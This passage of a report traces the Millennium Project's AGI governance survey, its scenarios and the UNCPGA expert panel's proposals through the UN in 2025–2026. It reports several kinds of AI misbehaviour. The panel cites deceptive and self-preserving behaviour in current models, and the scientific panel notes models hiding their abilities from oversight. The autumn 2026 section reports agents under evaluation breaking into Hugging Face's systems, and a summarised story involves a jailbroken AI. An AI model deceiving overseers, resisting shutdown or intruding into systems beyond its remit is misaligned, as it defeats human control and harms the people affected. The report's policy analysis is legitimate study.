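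Descriptions of the survey panel have varied much more. The table compares the draft with the publisher's description of the book, a review of the book (*The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, Wood, 2025), and two accounts from 2026. The later account, *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026), is a report on a talk by the Project's deputy director, Ibon Zugasti.

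| Date | Account | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Draft report | 338 signed in, 229 answered | 65 |
| August 2025 | Publisher's description | "300 AGI experts" in the whole book | 47 |
| August 2025 | Wood | 229 | Not given |
| 2026 | Project's page for the new volume | 335 | 65 |
| October 2026 | Di Berardo | 225 | 65 |

The publisher's figure of 47 countries matches the list of named participants, but its figure of "300 AGI experts" is harder to defend. It is close to the sum of the 55 Phase 1 experts and the 229 respondents, so it apparently counts all of them as AGI experts, although the publisher's description of the book says the Millennium Project's panel includes futurists, diplomats and philosophers. Di Berardo's figure of 225 is close to the number of people who answered, but it appears beside a count of 65 countries that covers everyone who signed in.

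The Project also became more confident about its recommendations. In the draft it called the regulations "potential", but by August 2026, in the press release for the new volume, it was describing the regulations and governance "that will be necessary". The volume still relied on the 2023 survey, so no new ratings justified the stronger language. In the same release, the Project said the first part drew on interviews with 55 thinkers, although in its own 2023 slides it had reported interviewing about 25.

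### Five scenarios to 2035

In Phase 3, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Glenn each wrote a scenario of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035. The Project had first drafts by July 2024, sent the scenarios out for peer review and published them in the 2026 volume. Di Berardo gives each scenario's title and a short description but does not say who wrote which.

| Scenario | Future | Closest match in Phases 1 and 2 |
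|---|---|---|
| Humanity Gets Lucky | Proactive international cooperation | Answers on managing the arms race |
| ASI Awakens | Decentralised models | The model of an AGI that no one owns |
| Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister | Institutions evolve and integrate rights | The Phase 1 question on rights for AGIs |
| UN AGI Governance | A UN-led system with several levels | The UN agency models and national licensing |
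| Too Little, Too Late | Institutions fail | Comments that the UN could not enforce rules |

FFRC (2023), the Finnish futures centre that discussed the Phase 1 report, recorded the original plan, in which the Delphi and Phase 1 would together "generate content" for the scenarios. The scenario descriptions suggest that both supplied themes, but none of the five scenarios is clearly about a TransInstitution, the highest-rated model in the survey, or about supervised computing centres. None of the survey's 41 requirements concerned rights for AGIs, so the third scenario draws more on Phase 1 than on the survey.

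Wood almost certainly wrote "Too Little, Too Late". The first part of a story that Wood published in *Dateline* in June 2024 has the same title (Wood, 2024). The story is about failed governance and ends in January 2036. Its narrator is an AI that survived because it was not connected to the rest of the world's electronics. The narrator recalls real warnings that people ignored, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners. In the fictional part, extremists use a jailbroken AI in 2028 to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Governments consider a stricter version of the EU's AI Act but never implement it.

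Later, after a religious movement with its own AI nearly causes a catastrophe, safety campaigners hope the shock will finally change people's minds. Developers who want faster progress instead conclude that they must build a superintelligence before somebody worse does, and they stop taking precautions. Conflicts over attempts to control the climate with AI lead to biological attacks and then the launch of nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems.

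Wood's story bears on a dispute in Phase 1, where one Chinese respondent wanted governments to wait until something went badly wrong before intervening. In the story, a disaster speeds up the race because each side fears what the other will do next. Unlike a rating out of ten, the story describes a plausible way for the waiting strategy to fail. It does not show how likely that failure is, and disasters have often led to stricter rules in aviation and medicine.

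Wood's story ends with 14 suggestions for avoiding this future. Some resemble ideas in the survey, including narrow AIs that help to oversee more powerful systems, and regulations that can change quickly. None of them refers to a rating or mentions licences, a UN agency or an off-switch. Wood later used almost the same title and opening for the first of four scenarios in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, an article in an online magazine.

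The ratings would have been hard to use for scenarios in any case, because they only show which rules people approved of, and a scenario writer needs to know what happens when a government adopts or ignores a rule. The written comments are more useful for this, such as those about hospitals that depend on an AGI or criminals who bribe its operators. The project could also have used scenarios to test the recommendations, as the former OECD expert wanted to do with draft treaties.

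All the authors came from within the study, which limited the range of views. Four were on the study team, and Goertzel was one of the 55 experts. They still disagree about a good deal, particularly decentralisation.

### Reviews and endorsements

Published reviews are scarce, and the most detailed one, by Wood, is not independent. Wood calls Glenn a friend and colleague, helped write the 22 questions, and conducted several of the interviews. Jaan Tallinn, who recommends the book, was one of the 55 experts and co-founded one of the study's funders. Goertzel wrote the foreword. *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), from the Project's South Asian network, SAFN, calls the book the most extensive international assessment to date. The Finnish discussion group of 2023 raised real criticisms of Phase 1, but its co-presenter, Sirkka Heinonen,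 is now on the Project's board.

Wood's review is mostly praise. It does mention that the book contains "many contradictory suggestions", which Wood thinks Glenn has combined successfully.

The most important point in the review is Wood's call for a global pause on AI that could lead to a self-improving AGI. He no longer thinks the priority is to work out how to govern AGI as it arrives. None of the survey's 41 requirements or five models was a pause, although Tallinn and Max Tegmark had argued for one in Phase 1. A participant who wanted to stop development could say so only in a comment.

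Wood estimated the chance of a pause at about two in three. Some people who replied online thought this far too high, and one put it at 1%. Wood replied that fear of a nuclear winter had helped to change the attitudes of American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s. The example shows that governments can change course when they recognise a shared danger. Wood acknowledges that a pause on AGI would be harder in one respect, because governments would have to define which research could lead to AGI before they could forbid it.

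The survey could still be useful to people who favour a pause. Wood's plan relies on independent auditors, remote shutdown and control of advanced chips, and participants rated similar measures. However, they rated these measures as conditions for operating an AGI, and someone might accept an audit as a requirement for a licence but reject it as a way to enforce a ban.

### A new survey on social coherence

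The Project is now running another Real-Time Delphi, this one on how AGI could affect social coherence by 2035. It defines coherence as people sharing enough of a common narrative to feel they belong to the same humanity, without having to be alike. The Project chose the subject because it found little detailed research on AGI's social effects other than unemployment.

Di Berardo (2026) reports in *Deadline extended* that the survey will stay open until 31 December 2026. Participants can still see how others are responding and revise their answers. In 2023 anyone could enter with a code from the Project's public website, but applicants now have to email Glenn a paragraph about their work in the field. This lets the organisers check applicants' expertise and gives Glenn more influence over who takes part.

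The order of the research has also changed. The AGI governance study went from expert opinions to ratings and then to scenarios. This time the survey results will first be used to write scenarios, which the Nodes will use in national workshops to recommend strategies. Further Real-Time Delphis will then assess how effective the strategies would be. The Project's research on work and technology similarly used three scenarios and 29 national workshops before a panel assessed the resulting actions. Participants in the later surveys should have a more definite future in mind when they rate proposals than the 2023 participants did.

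## How the results reached UN bodies and what followed

While the Millennium Project was turning its survey into a book, Glenn was trying to get AGI onto the agenda of the UN General Assembly. He made the most progress through the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), which asked him to chair a panel of experts on AGI. In May 2025 the panel called for a special session of the Assembly to discuss four proposals. The Assembly does not appear to have convened one by December 2026, although by then the UN was discussing the loss of human control over AI for other reasons.

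### What the UNCPGA can do

The Assembly elects a president each year to run its meetings. The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025) describes the UNCPGA as a forum of all living former presidents and the current one, which supports the president and provides institutional memory. The forum dates from 1992, and its members revived it in October 2022. A record fourteen former presidents attended its meeting in Bratislava in April 2025.

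The UNCPGA cannot pass resolutions for the Assembly or commit governments to action. At the time of the Bratislava meeting, it was still hoping to become a permanent observer, which would let it take part in the Assembly's work without a vote. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), by David Wood of the study team, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, where he says former members of the Commons often show more wisdom than they did in office. The Lords can amend and delay laws, so the comparison exaggerates the UNCPGA's powers. The former presidents do have access to ambassadors, ministers and the current president.

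Some news sites mistook the panel's report for a statement by the UN. Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* attributes a "cautionary statement" to the United Nations, and NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* also attributes the warning to the UN. Both articles name the UNCPGA but mistake what kind of body it is. Nine experts wrote the report in their personal capacities for the UNCPGA, a group of former officials, and the Assembly did not adopt it. The Millennium Project has added to the confusion by offering governments briefings on "the UN AGI report".

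The document number of the UNCPGA's Bratislava Declaration, A/79/885, can mislead in the same way. Slovakia hosted the meeting, and its acting representative at the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the declaration as an Assembly document (Galbavy, 2025, *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*). The number shows that one government wanted the others to read the text, not that they agreed with it. Resolutions that the Assembly has adopted have "RES" in their numbers.

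### From a consultation paper to the Seoul Declaration

Before the survey began, Glenn had submitted his European Commission paper on AGI to the UN's consultation on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that member states adopted in September 2024. In the paper, he warned that a treaty on AGI might take ten, twenty or more years to create and ratify, while some experts expected AGI within ten to twenty years. In one of its scenarios, a treaty authorises Interpol to freeze any unlicensed AGI, and a UN agency uses its own AGI to help keep the rules up to date.

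The paper contained no survey results, so it could only have introduced the UN to Glenn's ideas. There is no sign that it influenced the Compact. The Compact led to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in general, but not to an agency for AGI.

The next attempt was an open letter of 9 September 2024 with 230 signatories. The Millennium Project sent it jointly with the World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation to Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly. The signatories wanted a special session on AGI, at which the Assembly would set up a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention. The convention would have one section on narrow AI and another on AGI, and could lead to a specialised agency.

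The two sections separate ANI from AGI, as did the survey's model of a UN agency with a department for each, which came last in the Project's ranking. The division makes more sense in a treaty than in an agency, because a treaty has to specify which rules apply to which systems, even if a single office enforces them all.

Yang could not have granted the main request, a special session, alone. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council or a majority of member states, currently 97, must request one. The president can encourage governments to ask for one, so the letter was a reasonable way to get attention, but many foreign ministries would have had to act on it.

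Seven weeks later, the UNCPGA invited Glenn to Seoul to speak about the UN's role in the transition to AGI. According to *Mini Trip Report Korea* (Glenn, 2024), the former presidents' Seoul Declaration provided for a group to write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's president, which would lead to a special session. The former presidents also asked Glenn to help shape the statement. The next day, at a meeting organised by the Project's Korean Node, Glenn presented material from *State of the Future 20.0*, the volume containing the survey, to members of the Korean parliament and AI executives. They discussed a possible Korean licensing system for AGI and the country's role in a UN agency.

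The former presidents adopted much of Glenn's view. The passage of the Seoul Declaration that dw2 quotes defines AGI almost exactly as the study does, including the mention of self-edited code. The declaration adds that most AGI experts agree on this definition. The survey does not support that claim, because none of its questions tested agreement on the definition.

The declaration also instructed the panel to concentrate on AGI, build on the work of bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, and "stress the urgency" of the subject. The quoted passage lists more than ten earlier efforts on AI but not the Millennium Project's survey. The instruction about urgency settled one of the panel's conclusions before it met, so the panel's call for speed is not an independent finding.

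### The AGI panel and its report

The eight members besides Glenn were Renan Araujo of Brazil, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Stuart Russell of Britain and the United States, Jaan Tallinn of Estonia, Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria, José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica and Lan Xue of China. At least five of the nine had connections to the study. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn were among the 55 experts in Phase 1, and Glenn and Todorova were on the study team. Villalobos leads work on a draft AI treaty at the Future of Life Institute, one of the study's funders.

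The Millennium Project presents the study as the reason the UNCPGA asked Glenn to form and chair the panel. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the panel's nine members reached their conclusions. Bengio and Russell had both argued for similar measures before the survey opened. Where the panel agreed with the survey's participants, its members may already have held those opinions.

The panel had an interim report ready for the Bratislava meeting on 8 and 9 April 2025. The meeting's declaration is mostly about other matters, including Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General. In its one paragraph on AGI, the UNCPGA welcomed the interim report and asked the panel to finish its work soon. The UNCPGA's chairman, the South Korean politician Han Seung-soo, would then send the final report to the Assembly's president "for consideration and further action".

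This support was limited, since the former presidents endorsed none of the panel's proposals. They did support a special session of the Assembly elsewhere in the declaration, but its subject was the UN's 80th anniversary.

The final report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence: Urgent Considerations for the UN General Assembly*, came out on 28 May 2025. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the Assembly's president had received the report and that discussions about implementing it were under way. The announcement defined AGI more broadly than the Seoul Declaration did, as any AI able to match or surpass human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. It did not mention self-edited code, which Glenn had given as the reason for continuous audits.

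The panel named six consequences of doing nothing.

1. People could lose control of AGI with no way to regain it.
2. States and terrorists could use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction.
3. Attackers could disable power grids, hospitals and banks.
4. A few countries or companies could gain a monopoly over intelligence and production.
5. An AGI could pursue goals of its own and try to overpower humans.
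6. Humanity could miss out on benefits such as new medicines and an end to poverty.

The first and fifth overlap, because humans have lost control of any AGI that overpowers them. As early evidence for both, the panel cited deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in existing models. This shows that such behaviour can occur, but not how likely it is to lead to a catastrophe. The panel's argument for acting early depends more on how long governments need to negotiate. If AGI might arrive before 2030 and an international system takes years to build, waiting for better evidence could use up all the time available.

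### The panel's proposals compared with the survey

The observatory would track research relevant to AGI and give governments early warnings. A certification system would verify that an AGI was secure, under control, not deceptive and in line with human values. A framework convention would start with shared aims and leave details to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention did. It would also sort AGI into levels of risk, with stronger international measures at the higher levels. A study would determine whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible.

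| Panel's proposal | Closest items in the survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Special session of the Assembly | None | Came from the open letter's campaign, not the survey |
| Global AGI observatory | Monitoring for early signs of ASI (59%) and continual monitoring by a body like the IPCC (38%) | Would follow research in general and report to governments |
| International certification system | UN certification of national licensing procedures | Would certify the AGI's security, development and use instead of a country's procedure |
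| Framework convention on AGI | Compliance with a possible UN convention (57%) | Adds levels of risk, "red lines" and joint research facilities |
| Feasibility study on a UN agency | Two UN agency models, which 46% and 41% rated high or very high | Would examine an agency without committing anyone to create it |

The convention changed least between the survey and the panel's report, though the panel filled in some of the contents the survey had left open. National licensing had been central to the survey's scheme, but the panel's four proposals include it only as one measure a convention might require. The joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI resemble the survey's supervised computing centres, but the panel wanted countries to do research together, while the centres were mainly meant to control the most powerful chips.

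The four proposals omit specific rules for AGI systems, such as the survey's top-rated rule, on off-switches. The convention or certification system could still include such rules, and engineering standards don't suit a short report to diplomats. The proposals also omit the TransInstitution, which companies and civil society would have helped to run. The panel may have suggested institutions that governments could set up because it was advising an assembly of governments.

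The proposal for a UN agency became weaker over time. In August 2023, Glenn called for one outright. In the open letter a year later, a convention "could lead" to an agency, and by May 2025 the panel recommended only a feasibility study. The survey results would justify some caution, since neither version of a UN agency received one of the top two grades from a majority of respondents. But there is no evidence that the panel changed its position because of these results. The panel's nine members, who came from at least seven countries, also had to find wording they could all accept.

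There is a good argument for the softer request, since governments that oppose a new agency might still agree to study one, and the panel recognised that AGI is much more complex to manage than nuclear energy. But a study would delay any agency. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had strong American support, took three and a half years from President Eisenhower's speech in December 1953 to its founding in July 1957. Doing a study first would use up much of the decade in which the panel thought AGI might arrive, so the panel wanted it done quickly.

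A framework convention could take even longer. Countries agreed on the climate convention in 1992 and on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for richer countries, in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005. The observatory is the most realistic of the four proposals because the Assembly could create it by resolution, without a treaty that national parliaments would have to ratify. It would also provide evidence needed to carry out the other three, such as evidence about which abilities should move a system to a higher level of risk.

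### Briefings and another letter

Before the Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, The Millennium Project announced that Glenn and Todorova would attend a meeting of the UNCPGA in New York. It also expected the AGI report to come up when the Security Council discussed AI on 24 September, but this prediction, made two weeks in advance, doesn't show that the Council considered the report. Afterwards, The Millennium Project reported briefings at side events and a dinner with the Assembly's president. Glenn also spoke to a conference of former heads of government.

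These meetings brought the proposals to an experienced audience, but many of its members had left office. When the report came out in May, Wood was pessimistic that the Assembly would pay enough attention, and he urged readers to contact their own countries' foreign ministries. This was probably better advice than appealing to the president again, since only governments can request a special session.

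In November 2025, Glenn repeated the four proposals in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and argued that the UN's resolutions and Security Council meetings on AI had all left out AGI. In March 2026, he worked with the Club of Rome, an international network concerned with long-term global problems, on a new open letter that again requested a special session. More than thirty people signed it. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn complained that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would need a year to produce its first findings. The panel published them in less than four months, though its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

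In the slides for the UNCPGA in May 2026, Glenn still listed a request by member states for a special session under the heading "For Discussion". The campaign's plan had changed since 2024, when the committee of the willing was supposed to draft a convention. In the same slides, Glenn suggested that the committee carry out the feasibility study instead, while the Future of Life Institute worked on a draft treaty outside the UN.

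Another idea on the list was for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, to form a committee with AGI experts and write a model law for national licensing, a central but low-rated part of the survey's scheme. A parliament could adopt the law without waiting for 96 other countries, which is a practical advantage over a special session. But the first countries to adopt it might not be the ones where companies are building AGI.

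### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both came out of the Global Digital Compact, which predates the UNCPGA's AGI panel, so neither was a response to that panel's report. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members to serve in their personal capacities. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

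The panel can describe evidence and disagreements but may not prescribe policy. Like the survey's requirements, its remit leaves out military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven areas that range from economics and security to human rights and the welfare of children. The report mentions artificial general intelligence only in passing, as one of the things people have meant by AI. But it covers much of what Glenn means by the term under the heading of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. The first risk it lists there is loss of control, and the panel found that current oversight could not reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions.

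The panel also warned that without standardised, independent assessments like those for medicines and aircraft, the safety of AI depends largely on its developers' goodwill. Several survey participants had pointed to the same two industries. The panel treated monitoring after release as part of the solution, whereas participants had rated checks before licensing higher than checks during use. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, but few included any measure of whether they worked, which is a good reason to test an audit or certification scheme before basing a treaty on it.

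The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with nearly 4,000 people due to take part. According to the automatic transcript of the opening, the UN's *Setting the Scene*, the Estonian co-chair said the aim was to understand differences, not eliminate them, and to find areas of agreement. The meeting was therefore a discussion, not a negotiation over a convention.

In his speech, Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, help for poorer countries, and openness about AI's use of energy and water. Under safety, he wanted common minimum standards for the most advanced systems, common ways to test them, and a pledge to protect children. He warned that institutions built for machines that follow commands were "not ready for machines that decide", but he did not use the term AGI.

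The common standards come closest to the UNCPGA panel's certification system, though Guterres did not propose certificates or a body to issue them. The scientific panel does part of an observatory's job by publishing an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It has no specific mandate to track AGI, and it depends on information that AI companies disclose voluntarily or because governments require it.

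### Bengio's remarks and the case for present harms

One of the May 2026 slides is a quotation that Glenn attributes to Bengio. In it, Bengio regrets that the scientific panel has no working group on AGI, although one group covers misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and related safety problems. Bengio says most members worry much more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, "which also matter". Some members, both "ordinary academics" and people with ties to industry, had resisted more hypothetical subjects, and Bengio expected the report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow from it.

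The slide doesn't give a date or an original source, and the wording reads like a private message. It is one member's account of a confidential disagreement, told to someone campaigning for more work on AGI, and the other members may have described their reasons differently. Bengio's prediction was wrong, because the July report did name loss of control as a risk. The members may have changed their minds, or those who wanted to include it may have won the argument.

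The members who put present harms first had strong reasons. The report cites an estimate that people had turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has given "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in a medical sentence. Governments can act on these harms now, through their own laws and hospitals, even if they have no influence over the companies building the most advanced AI.

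*UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, an article from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, cites a 2024 finding that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives. Their governments could reasonably suspect that a UN debate on AGI would become a conversation between the United States, China and a few companies. Scientists also have better evidence about how chatbots affect teenagers than about AGI, which does not exist, and a panel that speculated too freely could lose the trust it needs.

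The main reply is that evidence about a catastrophe may come too late to prevent it. The scientific panel recognises this as an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy in general. A child harmed by a chatbot needs help today. But governments can still correct a bad law on chatbots, whereas they might be unable to reverse the loss of control over a powerful AI. This is a good argument for including loss of control in the panel's work, but it does not show that the subject should have priority over present harms or needs a working group with AGI in its name.

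The two concerns also share some remedies. Independent testing, incident reports and monitoring after release would help catch both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an agent that ignores orders to stop. Other remedies, such as a limit on research into self-improving AI, would address mainly one concern and do little for people affected by the other, such as speakers of Tigrinya.

### Autumn 2026

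In July, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explained that three conditions had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

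The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could reliably control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. Four months after Glenn's slides, the panel was presenting the subject to world leaders, though its members had reportedly resisted it before. The incident seems to have done more to cause this change than the UNCPGA's report or the two open letters.

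The next day, Guterres asked the Assembly for "responsible pacing" of AI and more safeguards. Less than an hour later, Donald Trump told the same audience that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks. France, which had called the meeting, argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security easier to obtain. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting discussion "drift toward global governance".

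The Security Council can address the military questions that the Assembly excluded from its panel and Dialogue, and it can impose binding measures unless a permanent member such as the United States vetoes them. Outside the Council, the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents around that time. The former OECD expert in Phase 1 planned to begin with these two countries, and the agreement resembles the first steps of that plan, but it does not create the universal system that the UNCPGA's panel wanted.

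The United States has no veto over a special session of the Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's general debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. That is more than the 97 governments needed to request a session, but governments that raised AI do not necessarily want a session on AGI. Many of them care more about access to AI or its present effects, which they can already discuss at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.
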